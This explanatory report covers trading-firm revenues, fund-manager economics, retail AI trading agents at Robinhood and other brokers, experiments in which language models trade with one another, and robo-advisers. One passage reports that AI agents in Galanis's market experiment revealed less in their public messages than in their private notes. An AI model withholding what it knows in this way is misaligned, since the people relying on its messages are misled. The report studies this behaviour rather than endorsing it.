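Jane Street had trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, 11% more than the bank JPMorgan Chase, its nearest rival, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Trading revenue is what a firm makes on its trades and on the securities it holds, before salaries and most other costs. Citadel Securities took in $12.2 billion, Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) reported.

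Both firms had beaten those totals by the autumn of 2026. Jane Street passed $40 billion by mid-August. Citadel Securities, which handles more than a third of American small investors' share trades, passed $15 billion by the end of September, according to the Chinese-language 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026). Its revenue reached $7.3 billion in the second quarter, nearly half of the nine-month total, then fell to just over $3.4 billion in the third.

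Jane Street's total for 2026 includes a loss of about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in roughly a decade. Bloomberg's report *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributed part of the loss to the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies, and part to bad bets in Asian share markets. Reuters attributed the full $15 billion to the hedge fund (Sen, 2026, in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*). Bloomberg's account is probably more accurate, because the Wall Street Journal, cited by eFinancialCareers, put the loss on the stake at no more than $7 billion. Jane Street had not publicly confirmed the $15 billion figure by mid-November, but one of its partners called July "a bad month" in an internal note that Bloomberg quoted.

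### Why revenue doesn't measure small investors' losses

Small investors' losses are only one source of trading firms' revenue. The research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich estimated that non-bank trading firms took in $114 billion in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). Market making, which includes filling small investors' orders, brought in $30.2 billion, and the firms' own bets and investments brought in the other $84.3 billion. Market makers also trade with pension funds, hedge funds and banks, including in government bonds and currencies, where small investors do little of the trading.

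Some of the revenue comes at no other trader's expense. Investments in private companies and funds added about $830 million to Jane Street's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 12% of the total, mostly from a stake in the AI company Anthropic (Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025)). The gain on that stake is closer to a market return than to a trading gain, because all of Anthropic's shareholders benefit when investors value the company more highly.

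The firms' results also rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with small investors. In the second quarter of 2025, Jane Street's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $10.1 billion, while Citadel Securities' fell 8%, to $2.4 billion. IFR's *Trading titans diverge, as Jane Street’s prop push pays off* (2025) attributes the gap to their different businesses. Citadel Securities mostly fills orders from online brokers and holds positions for milliseconds to seconds. Jane Street holds many of its positions for minutes or hours and bets more of its own money on the direction of prices. If both firms had earned most of their revenue from small investors' orders, their results would probably have moved in the same direction.

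Volatile markets also raise revenue, because people trade more and market makers charge more for the risk of holding a position. Citadel Securities' revenue tripled from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Small investors surely paid some of the increase, since payments to brokers for option orders set a record that quarter. But Goldman estimates that individuals' share of US stock trading fell over roughly the same year.

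Proprietary firms in India's derivatives market together made about $4.7 billion before costs in the year to March 2026, about 4% of the $114 billion. That market is one of the few where researchers can add up what individuals lose.

July's losses show how much money professionals can take from one another. Situational Awareness had borrowed heavily to buy shares in AI companies, and when prices fell its lenders demanded more collateral. It had to sell most of its portfolio to Citadel, a hedge fund manager founded by Ken Griffin, who also founded Citadel Securities. Citadel paid about 10% less than the market price, according to 证券时报's *罕见爆仓，华尔街巨头巨亏1000亿，发生了什么？* (2026). Citadel's main fund, Wellington, was up about 0.45% for July before the last week and finished the month up 5.9%. The gain came from Situational Awareness's investors, including Jane Street.

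Public filings aren't enough to determine how much these firms make from anyone. Jane Street reported owning 23.8 million Nvidia shares at the end of September 2026, twice as many as in June. In November, Nvidia's share price fell nearly 13% in five days because of a scandal that ended in its chief executive's resignation. Chittum (2026) points out in *Jane Street more than doubled its Nvidia stake last quarter, filings reveal* that the filing omits short positions and purchase dates, so the firm could have made money from the fall.

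### What owners and employees keep

Owners keep most of the revenue at the most successful firms. The table gives second-quarter results. The figures for Jane Street come from IFR, those for Hudson River Trading from Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*, those for Citadel Securities from Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*, and those for Virtu, a listed market maker, from Chmiel (2026), *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*.

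| Firm | Year | Revenue | Profit | Profit per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 2025 | $10.1 billion | $6.9 billion | $68 |
| Hudson River Trading | 2026 | $11.4 billion | $7.4 billion | $65 |
| Citadel Securities | 2026 | $7.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $45 |
| Virtu | 2026 | $1.19 billion | $0.28 billion | $24 |

The comparison is rough because Jane Street's figure is an operating profit, the others are net profits, and Virtu's revenue includes money that it passes on to others. Virtu had $717.9 million left after payments for orders, exchange fees and the cost of borrowing shares and cash to trade with, according to Quartr's *Virtu Financial (VIRT) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. So about $40 of every $100 of revenue went mainly to brokers, exchanges and lenders. Virtu expects to spend a little over a fifth of the remaining $60 on cash pay, or about $14. With $24 of profit,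 that leaves about $22 for technology, pay in shares, interest on its own debt, taxes and other costs.

Jane Street paid its staff $9.38 billion in 2025, more than double the year before and an average of $2.68 million each (Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026)). That was about 24% of its revenue. At its London partnership in 2024, six partners shared $1.2 billion, nearly all of which went to a single company not named in the accounts, and 688 employees shared $753 million, eFinancialCareers reported. Of those employees, 226 were traders, 286 worked in technology and 176 worked in infrastructure.

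Jane Street's owners leave much of their profit in the firm. Its own capital grew by nearly 2,000% after 2016, to about $45 billion, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted as Visit in Rajasthan's *Jane Street Compensation*, which implies it had about $2 billion in 2016. The firm can now hold positions that it would once have had to decline or finance with outside money.

Hedge fund staff can do well even in years when clients don't. Citadel charged its three main funds nearly $4.5 billion in operating costs for 2025, 4% more than the year before, although returns fell. The funds gained $5.3 billion (Bloomberg's *Citadel’s Sticky Employee Pay Weighed on $5.3 Billion Gains* (2026)). If that gain is after costs, the costs took 46 cents of every dollar the funds made. If it is before costs, they took 85 cents.

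### Why clients may get none of the gain

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain why clients of a skilled hedge fund or mutual fund may earn no more than they would in an index fund. They assume that investors move their money to managers who have done well, and that managers find it harder to beat the market as their funds grow, because they run out of good ideas and their larger orders push prices against them.

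Suppose a manager can beat the market by 4 percentage points with a tiny fund but loses one point of that advantage for every $1 billion under management. The manager charges 1% a year.

| Size of fund | Advantage before fees | Money won from the market | Manager's fee | Left for clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3 points | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $2 billion | 2 points | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million |
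| $3 billion | 1 point | $30 million | $30 million | nothing |

When the fund manages $1 billion, its clients beat the index by 2 percentage points after fees. Other investors join until the fund reaches $3 billion and nobody gains by moving money in or out. The manager is as skilled as before, but now only the manager profits from that skill. Because skill is scarce and investors' money is plentiful, clients compete away their own share of the profits.

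The manager could earn even more by charging 2%. New money would then stop arriving when the fund reached $2 billion, and fees would total $40 million, the most this manager can win from the market at any fund size. The manager could also earn $40 million by charging 1%, if clients brought in $4 billion and the manager picked shares with half of it and put the rest in an index. In this model, the percentage fee determines how large the fund grows but not how much a sensible manager earns.

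The model also explains why investors chase last year's winners, which looks foolish because those winners seldom keep winning. In the example, people who joined late after seeing the 2-point gain earned the same as they would have in an index fund, so chasing the gain did them no harm.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring skill in the mutual fund industry*, tested this by measuring skill in dollars, multiplying each fund's return above comparable index funds, before fees, by the fund's size. Percentage returns would mislead because the manager in the table looks three times as good at $1 billion as at $3 billion but wins $30 million from the market either way. They found that the average fund won about $3.2 million a year and that differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. The better managers ran larger funds and collected more in fees, as Berk and Green's argument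 predicts, and skill showed up mostly in a fund's size rather than its percentage return.

The average fund won $270,000 a month in 2000 dollars, but the median fund lost $20,000, according to a summary by CXO Advisory. A minority of funds therefore produced more than the group's entire net gain. In a 2002 draft, Berk and Green estimated that 80% of managers were skilled enough to earn back their fees. Both results can be right, because a manager who would beat the market with $50 million may fail to do so with $5 billion.

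Clients of active funds do worse than the model predicts. Most funds trail their indexes after fees, and the gap persists over decades, whereas funds would match their indexes on average if clients moved their money as readily as the model assumes. Many savers probably leave money in a poor fund for years, or can choose only among the funds in their employer's retirement plan. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025) argues that the model itself mishandles what happens when gains or losses push a fund away from its best size. In the paper's alternative model, managers claim to be good at interpreting public information, and clients gradually learn whether the claim is true.

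*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun, Yang and Zhang, 2024) estimates hedge funds' use of generative AI from how closely their trades follow ChatGPT's assessments of companies' calls with analysts. By this measure, use rose sharply after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the funds that adopted it earned 2 to 4 percentage points a year more than the others, after adjusting for risk. The period is short, and the adopters may have been improving in other ways too. The measure could also count funds whose analysts reached the same conclusions as ChatGPT without using it.

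In Berk and Green's model, clients would keep such a gain only temporarily. Suppose AI raises the manager's starting advantage from 4 points to 6. The fund's best size becomes $3 billion, at which it wins $90 million a year instead of $40 million. Clients gain until enough new money arrives or the manager raises the fee, after which the manager gets the whole extra $50 million. This assumes rival funds don't have the same AI.

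### When every firm can rent the same model

Suppose three wholesalers want one broker's orders, which are worth $100 million a year to each of them after costs. They bid against one another until the winner pays the broker nearly $100 million. One wholesaler then builds a model that makes the orders worth $120 million to it. It can win them by paying slightly more than $100 million and keep almost $20 million.

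Now suppose an AI company rents that model to any wholesaler for $5 million a year. After the fee, the orders are worth $115 million to each of the three wholesalers, so the bidding rises to nearly that amount. The broker gets almost $15 million more, the AI company gets $5 million, and the winning wholesaler gains almost nothing. The customers who placed the orders gain only if competition makes the broker pass some of the money on. Better AI still creates value in this example, but most of it goes to the broker because competitors can't copy its supply of orders.

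Trading firms pay brokers for small investors' orders, and fourteen large American brokers collected $4.4 billion this way in 2025. Global Trading's *Options on a high* put Citadel Securities' payments for option orders at about $100 million, while the firm's revenue averaged more than $1 billion a month. If the payments also cover a month, the firm was giving brokers about a tenth of its revenue for those orders.

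Capital is scarce when it is most valuable. Citadel didn't need a better forecast to profit from Situational Awareness's portfolio in July, because the seller was desperate and few other buyers could have taken on so many shares within days. Jane Street raised $14.6 billion by selling bonds in August, partly to pay for technology and new trading strategies. Speed is also scarce, because only one firm can be first. Six firms together won more than 80% of the London races, and they had to spend much of their winnings on staying ahead.

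Sellers of private data have a reason to keep it scarce. In the example of the share worth $110, a single fund that has read the report makes $2,500, while nine funds make $900 between them. Those profits are the most a private supplier could collect for the same information. The companies that count cars from space therefore earn more from a few expensive subscriptions than from many cheap ones, at least while the information is useful only for trading. AI companies have a reason to sell widely instead, because a language model has millions of users who never trade.

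Trading firms also compete for computing power. The head of AI at Hudson River Trading has said that the firm will have dramatically more computing capacity in 2027. The sellers of that capacity profit whichever trading firm wins. Jane Street has partly hedged against this by investing early in Anthropic and in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. If AI suppliers end up with the trading profits, Jane Street will get part of them back as a shareholder.

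People who can put the models to use are also scarce. Sheng and his colleagues traced adopters' higher returns partly to the AI specialists the funds employed. If specialists can take their skill to a rival, a fund has to pay them much of what they add. Average pay of $2.68 million at Jane Street suggests that many specialists know they can demand this.

Rising costs can absorb a trading gain. Virtu's trading income in the second quarter of 2026 was 31% higher than a year earlier, but its operating expenses rose by almost 30% and its net profit fell by 2.7%. Some of those costs rise automatically with trading volume, so AI and higher pay can't account for all of the increase.

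### Which households get a share

Ordinary savers can't buy shares in Jane Street, Citadel Securities or Hudson River Trading because they are private companies. Anyone can buy shares in Virtu, and a fund that covers the whole American market owns a little of it. American hedge funds generally accept only people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million excluding their home, and many require $5 million in investments. The most successful funds may not accept outsiders. For two decades, Renaissance Technologies has reserved its Medallion fund, among the most profitable in history, for current and former employees.

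Savers once had a larger claim on trading profits, because banks did more of the trading and most big banks are listed companies whose shares savers can own. Banks still earned $260.7 billion from trading in 2025. But their trading revenue grew by 13% that year while non-bank firms' revenue grew by 45%, which implies the non-bank share of the combined total rose from about 25% to 30%. Some of that increase reflects gains on private investments, and Crisil Coalition Greenwich doubts it will last.

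Savers can also lend to the winners. Pimco, Capital Group and Fidelity, which manage money for millions of people, bought Jane Street's bonds in August. Lenders earn interest but no share of the profits. If the $14.6 billion of bonds paid 6% a year, the interest would be about $880 million, or 2% of the firm's revenue in 2025. In exchange, bondholders were fairly safe in July, when the firm lost money and its owners took the loss.

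Pension funds invest in hedge funds on behalf of people who could never do so directly, but the gains are small. If a pension fund puts 7% of its money into hedge funds that beat the market by 2 points a year after fees, the whole pension fund earns an extra 0.14%, or $140 a year on savings of $100,000. Berk and Green would expect a smaller gain. If the plan promises a fixed pension based on salary, even the $140 goes to the employer or the taxpayers who have to make up any shortfall. Investors in the funds of hedge funds that French studied paid fees of 6.48%, more than three times the 2-point gain assumed here.

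### Do the rich get better returns?

Trading profits matter much less for inequality than who owns shares. The value of American households' shares rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, more than 90 times what all non-bank trading firms took in during 2025. That was an unusually good quarter, but the richest 10% of households own about 87% of household stock wealth, so they collect most of the gain in any good quarter.

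Richer people earn higher percentage returns. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used 12 years of Norwegian tax records and found that people at the 90th percentile of wealth earned 18 percentage points a year more on net worth than people at the 10th. Debt exaggerates the difference, because people near the bottom owe nearly as much as they own. The researchers attribute some of the gap to financial knowledge and some to risk and the size of people's holdings. In Sweden, *Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) found that the rich earned more mainly by taking more of the risk of owning shares and businesses. Anyone can take some of that risk through an index fund.

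Part of the gap comes from trading. An, Lou and Shi (2022), in *Wealth Redistribution in Bubbles and Crashes*, studied Chinese household accounts during the share boom and crash of 2014 and 2015. The largest 0.5% of accounts gained about 250 billion yuan through active trading, and the smallest 85% lost about as much, roughly 30% of what each group started with. In calmer periods the gap in returns was about a tenth as large. These winners were wealthy individuals, so the transfer did not depend on trading firms.

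Small accounts can also fall behind even when their average returns match those of large accounts. *Do the Rich Get Richer in the Stock Market?* (Campbell, Ramadorai and Ranish, 2019) found that larger Indian share accounts had no higher average return in any one period but grew faster because they were better diversified. A $100 account that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero but ends with $75. If it gains 10% and then loses 10%, it ends with $99.

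*Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) is the closest to a study of what AI might do. In its model, some investors can process more information than others. When information technology improves, the gap in investment income widens, even if everyone's capacity grows in the same proportion. The skilled investors learn more about risky assets and buy more of them, which raises prices and lowers the return for everyone else. The less skilled respond by moving into safer assets.

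Suppose shares are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than a savings account, and a small investor with $100 keeps $60 in shares. The shares add $3 a year to what the savings account would pay. Better-informed investors then bid up prices until the extra return is 4 points, and the small investor, expecting to lose to them, cuts the holding to $40. The gain falls to $1.60. About two-thirds of the drop comes from holding fewer shares and the rest from the lower return. A small investor who stops picking shares but puts the same $60 into an index fund would still gain $2.40 a year.

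## Will small investors do better with AI agents of their own?

An AI agent can give a small investor cheap research and help them stick to a plan. It can't give every customer a trading gain, because the gains have to come from other traders, many of whom are professionals with better data and AI of their own. Agents for ordinary customers are so new that most of the evidence comes from experiments in which AI models trade with one another. These experiments give little reason to expect that most customers will beat the market.

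### Setting up an agent

In May 2026 Robinhood let customers connect outside AI agents, such as Claude Code or Codex, to its trading system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other companies' tools and data. On September 29 the broker announced agents that work inside its own app and need no technical knowledge. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would have access that week. Robinhood (2026) said only that the agents would be available "soon" to eligible customers in the United States. They were live by the earnings call on October 27, though chief executive Vlad Tenev said they were still at an early stage, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

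The customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it, moves money in and chooses a model. In the demonstration Roberts watched, the choices were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The customer then types an instruction, which can be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock" or as broad as a request to research and run a whole strategy. Robinhood also announced Loops, which turns an instruction into a standing order. A Loop might check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or look for opportunities overnight.

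On Robinhood, an agent can spend only the money in its own account, and customers can limit how much it trades at a time. Customers approve each trade unless they switch that setting off. If they do, they still bear the loss from any bad trade the agent makes, as PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) points out. Robinhood maintains that hosting agents isn't financial advice. The separate account protects the rest of a customer's savings but doesn't improve the agent's trades.

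GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three models, is free until the end of 2026. Customers pay the standard rate for the other two per token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Executives told Roberts that the cost would be negligible for most transactions. Customers can also subscribe to data services for their agents, from $5 a month for weather forecasts to $30 a month for a tool that looks for options trades.

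More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts by late September, up from nearly 100,000 in July. By late October the accounts held over $250 million, more than twice as much as in July. That is about $1,700 an account, or less if many more customers have joined since September, and about 0.06% of the assets customers keep at Robinhood.

Robinhood also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts took these uses for transactions, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool. The total averages about 200 uses a day per account, and few people with $1,700 trade that often.

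### How much access brokers allow

Other brokers are more cautious. Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as a customer (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Chief executive Rick Wurster told financial advisers that Schwab might see one particular agent try 30 to 50 times a week, which is very few for a firm that looks after $13.33 trillion. Schwab is instead testing a connection that it controls. The trial began with a single AI model and doesn't let the model move money out of an account (EconoTimes, 2026, *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*). JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America also restrict outside agents.

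Interactive Brokers lets AI advise but not trade, while Public, a smaller American broker, has built its own agent, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* (2026). Public also accepts customers' own agents, as do eToro and Coinbase. On August 25, Germany's Scalable Capital became the first bank in Europe to let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude or Grok to their accounts.

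Safety is a good reason for brokers to control agents' access to accounts, since an agent with a customer's password could empty the account. Brokers also have a commercial reason, because an agent that can log in anywhere could compare brokers and move its owner's money to the cheapest. Schwab's shares fell more than 6% in one day after Meta unveiled Muse, a consumer agent, so some investors seem to see outside agents as competition.

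### What an agent could do better than its owner

The most obvious improvement is in research. A person with a job can't read the annual reports of 50 companies, but an agent can do it overnight. It can also use data that small investors could never afford. The subscriptions Robinhood has announced include a satellite imagery service for $10 a month. Hedge funds that bought satellite counts of cars outside stores profited at individual investors' expense, so cheap images might reduce that disadvantage.

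Cheap images would help small investors mainly by preventing losses. An investor who had them would be less likely to buy shares from a hedge fund that knew the store was empty. But that investor wouldn't earn what the first hedge funds earned, because information that thousands of people can buy for $10 soon affects the share price, and then nobody earns much from it. The service may also leave out the car counts that made the images valuable.

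How much an agent helps also depends on the task. In an experiment at a large consulting firm, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved people's work on tasks within its abilities but made it worse on tasks just beyond them. Summarizing a report is clearly within a current model's abilities. Making money depends on judging whether the share price already reflects the report, which is much harder.

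Agents could also protect people from their own habits, such as trading too often. The American households that traded most in the 1990s trailed the market by 6.5 percentage points a year. A customer could tell an agent to put $100 into an index fund every month, never sell, and ignore any later request to buy options, though the customer could always change the instruction. But brokers that earn money when customers trade have little reason to promote that use. Robinhood presents its agents as tools for active traders. An agent can also work all night, which removes the limit that tiredness and boredom ordinarily put on how much people trade.

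Third, an agent might place orders better. It could use limit orders to avoid paying the spread, and cancel them when bad news comes out. Faster programs would still trade against some of those orders before the agent could cancel them, but it wouldn't leave an order unattended for hours.

The possible saving is small, though. In the experiment with identical orders at five brokers, buying and selling $100 of shares through Robinhood cost 31 cents. Perfect order placement would save about $5 a year for a customer with $1,700 who replaces every share once a year.

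### What happens when models trade with each other

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can work out what other traders know from trading prices. Three agents took turns trading contracts that paid £1 if a company met a profit target and nothing if it didn't. Each agent had £1,000 and some private information, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million. Their combined information was always enough to tell whether the company met the target.

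In one version, the contract paid £1 only if sales had passed a million in all three countries, and each agent knew the result for one country. Each country had a 50% chance of success. If all three succeeded, the first agent to trade knows only its own country's result, so it should value the contract at 25 pence and buy or sell until the price gets there. It would have pushed the price toward zero if its country had failed, so the second agent can infer from the 25 pence price that the first country succeeded. The second agent knows that its own country succeeded too, so it should raise the price to 50 pence, and the third should then raise it to £1.

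The agents didn't always manage this. The price in the typical market of this kind ended at 73 pence. It came close to £1 in the two easier versions. In the hardest version, each agent knew about both of the other countries but not its own, and the typical price was 50 pence, no better than a coin toss. Galanis ran these tests in January 2026 with eight models, some already old. In April he repeated them with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but no better in the hardest, although they were less often confidently wrong.

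Confident mistakes matter because of how the market pays. An automatic market maker took the other side of every trade, and its pricing rule implies that:

combined profit of the three agents = £100 × ln(final price of the correct contract ÷ its starting price)

If the correct contract starts at 50 pence and ends at 91 pence, the agents together make about £60. If it ends at 1 penny, they lose about £391, more than the profit from six good markets. Galanis found that the typical market was fairly accurate but that the average was very poor, mostly because of the worst fifth. An agent could therefore do well for months and still lose its customer money overall.

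Better models mainly helped by avoiding these disasters. An agent's profit rose with its own score on a general index of AI ability and fell as the group's average score rose. If the same holds in real markets, a customer gains little from a better model when everyone else upgrades too. Customers who use Robinhood's free model also get the weakest of the three on offer.

Professionals can afford to use the best model for every decision. If a thorough analysis of one company costs $20, that is 1.2% of a $1,700 account but only 0.0002% of a $10 million position.

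The experiment made it easier for agents to profit than a share market would. Its market maker paid for accurate prices, so all three agents could profit at once. In a share market, one trader's gain above the market return comes from someone else.

### Selling winners and chasing trends

Agents may also have some of the habits that lose people money. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) simulated a market with one kind of share and tested 14 recent language models as traders. In most sessions, 20 copies of the same model traded with each other for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% interest a round, and each share paid either 0.4 or 1.0 units a round with equal probability, an average of 0.7. A share was therefore worth 14 units, the amount of cash that would earn 0.7 a round in interest.

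The models tended to sell shares that had risen and keep those that had fallen. Researchers also find this pattern, called the disposition effect, in small investors. The models also expected recent price movements to continue. When prices rose well above 14, the agents wrote plans to buy because the price was rising and to ride the bubble.

The agents' trades followed their forecasts closely, whereas human investors often don't act on their own forecasts because they are busy or find trading a nuisance. This is an advantage only if the forecasts are good. An agent that wrongly expects a share to keep rising will buy it, while a person with the same forecast may never get round to it.

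Instructions made a large difference. The bubbles shrank when Ouyang and Sui told the models to avoid particular biases and grew when they encouraged the same biases. A customer who tells an agent to "buy whatever is going up" may therefore get more trend-chasing than they wanted. One who tells it to ignore the price they paid for a stock may avoid the disposition effect. But removing a bias doesn't give the agent any information about a company that other traders lack.

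Results from other experiments are more mixed. Galanis cites Henning and colleagues (2025), who found that language models in a similar market kept prices close to the share's real value, while people regularly produced bubbles. He also cites Saxena and colleagues (2026), who saw everything from accurate prices to bubbles and found that advanced models exploited weaker ones. The exploitation result fits his own finding about relative ability, and it suggests that traders with advanced models might profit from a customer using a free one.

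### Why backtests look so good

A backtest runs a trading strategy on past prices. Developers like backtests because they can simulate ten years of trading in an afternoon. But backtests of language models are flawed because the models' training data may already include what happened next.

A model trained on text up to early 2026 has been trained on thousands of articles about Nvidia's rise. If a developer tests it by having it choose shares as of January 2023, it may choose Nvidia because of those articles, even if the developer gives it only news from 2022. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't reliably help, because the articles affect its choices in ways that nobody can easily see. The safest test uses events after the model's training ended, but that leaves only a few months of data, and a newer model has usually replaced the old one by the time there is enough.

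*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to the end of September 2026 and found 80 studies that tested complete trading agents. Only 50 reported keeping their data in proper time order, 47 reported including trading costs, and 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, which arises when a developer tests a strategy on the companies in an index today and leaves out those that have failed. Some researchers may have taken these precautions without mentioning them, but readers have no way to know.

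Leaving out trading costs can make a losing strategy look profitable. An agent that replaces its whole portfolio every day and gains 0.1% a day before costs would earn about 28% over 250 trading days. With the cheapest account in the six-account experiment, where buying and selling together cost 0.07%, it would earn about 8%. At Robinhood, where they cost 0.31%, it would lose about 41%.

Trials with real money avoid these problems, but those run so far have been short, with poor results. The models that traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in early 2026 lost money on both, though newer models may do better.

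### Do people trade better with a chatbot?

Many people already ask chatbots about money. PYMNTS' research arm found that 37% of the heaviest users of AI rely on it as their main tool for managing money. It is much harder to find out whether they do better as a result.

*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) compares share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during the outages, especially for companies that had just released news, so some investors seem to have relied on ChatGPT to interpret news before trading. But volume doesn't show whether they traded well, because every trade has a buyer and a seller. It also doesn't distinguish small investors from professionals who used ChatGPT. The study concerns early versions of ChatGPT, which couldn't place orders.

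Brokers' account records would give a better answer. Comparing customers who use agents with those who don't would be misleading, because people who open an agent account probably already traded more than average. If Robinhood gave a new feature to a random half of the customers who asked for it, and to the other half six months later, comparing the two groups over those six months would show how the feature affected returns. The figures Robinhood has promoted so far, on accounts, money and tool use, measure only how popular the agents are.

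### Thousands of customers, a few models

Agents could also make small investors trade more alike. Robinhood's customers choose from a handful of models made by two companies, and Scalable Capital's customers use some of the same ones. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that AI's effect on markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are and how many firms share the same systems. The paper relies on a theoretical model and doesn't measure how similar real agents' trades are.

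Suppose the owners of one in ten of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts ask for a promising small company on the same morning, and the model suggests the same one to all of them. If each invests $500, they buy $7.5 million of shares. That would hardly affect Nvidia's share price. But if the small company's shares normally trade $5 million a day, its price would jump, and the customers whose orders arrived last would pay the most. The price would probably fall back when the buying stopped.

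A hedge fund could predict which stocks small investors' AI agents will buy by renting the same model, asking it the same question a thousand times and counting how often it names each company. The fund could then buy the most popular stock before those investors do and sell it to them at a higher price. Fast traders already try to predict what small investors will buy, and shared models could make that easier.

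The effect would be weaker because customers write different instructions, hold different shares and run their agents at different times. Language models also give varied answers to the same question, because they choose their words partly at random. And all the accounts combined hold $250 million, which is still too little to move most share prices.

Roberts also worries that agents might confer and buy or sell the same share together. Galanis's experiment offers some reassurance. He let agents post public messages in some of the markets, and in nearly all of these they revealed less than they wrote in their private notes. The messages didn't make prices significantly more accurate. Real agents could behave differently, especially if someone built them to cooperate, and they could also make the same trade without communicating.

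### What a $1,700 account has to earn

Maya puts $1,700 into an agent account, about the Robinhood average, and subscribes to a data service for $10 a month. Her agent runs once each trading day and uses 5 cents' worth of tokens per run. The token figure is invented, since the actual cost depends on the model and the task. Over a year the agent replaces her whole portfolio 12 times, and trading costs 31 cents for every $100 bought and sold. Her brother Leo does the same with $17,000.

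| Cost over a year | Maya ($1,700) | Leo ($17,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Data subscription | $120 | $120 |
| Tokens | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Buying and selling | $63 | $632 |
| Total | $196 | $765 |
| Trading gain needed to break even | 11.5% | 4.5% |

Maya's agent has to beat the market by 11.5 percentage points to match an index fund, ignoring the fund's small fee. The hedge funds that adopted generative AI early earned 2 to 4 points a year more than the others, so her agent would need to gain roughly three times the top of that range. Leo's costs come mostly from trading, so he could cut his break-even to about 1.4% by replacing his portfolio twice a year instead of 12 times. Maya would still need almost 8.5% if she did the same, because most of her costs come from the subscription, which stays the same however little she trades.

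If Maya used a free model instead of the subscription and replaced her portfolio once a year, she would need a gain of only about 0.3%. But an agent that trades so little has few chances to earn even that, and she could avoid the problem by buying an index fund herself.

A small investor won't be able to tell from her own results whether her agent is any good. A portfolio of a few shares can easily finish a year 20 percentage points above or below the market by luck. If that is the usual spread of her results and the agent beats the market by an average of 4 points a year, she would need about 100 years of results to tell its skill from luck with reasonable confidence.

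## What do savers gain from robo-advisers, and who checks them?

A robo-adviser charges a fee to do roughly what Maya could do herself by buying index funds. It chooses and maintains a portfolio that suits the client, and it can be useful without making trading gains. Most robo-advisers follow fixed rules, so the evidence about them concerns automation more than AI.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

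A new client answers questions about her age, income and savings, when she will need the money, and what she would do if it lost a fifth of its value. The software turns the answers into a risk score, and the score into a mix of shares and bonds. *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) describes how the fund manager Vanguard puts each client on one of five "glide paths", schedules for changing the mix as the client's goal gets closer.

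The mix usually comes from a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, which weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance. With only two funds, one holding shares and one that is safe, the best proportion is:

proportion in shares = expected extra return on shares ÷ (client's risk aversion × variance of shares)

Suppose shares return 5 percentage points a year more than the safe fund on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, which makes the variance 0.0256. A client with a risk aversion of 3 should hold 0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.0256), or 65%, in shares. A more nervous client with a risk aversion of 6 should hold 33%. These figures are less precise than they look, because nobody knows what shares will return. If the software assumes a gap of 4 points instead of 5, the first client's allocation to shares drops to 52%. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto,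 Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) reports that firms typically keep the details of their estimates to themselves.

The software then buys an index fund for each part of the mix, and rebalances when prices push the portfolio off its target. If a client has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and shares rise 20% while bonds stay flat, shares grow from 60% of the portfolio to 64%. Selling $480 of shares and buying bonds with the money restores the 60/40 mix. Vanguard's program checks every quarter and trades only if the proportions are far from the target.

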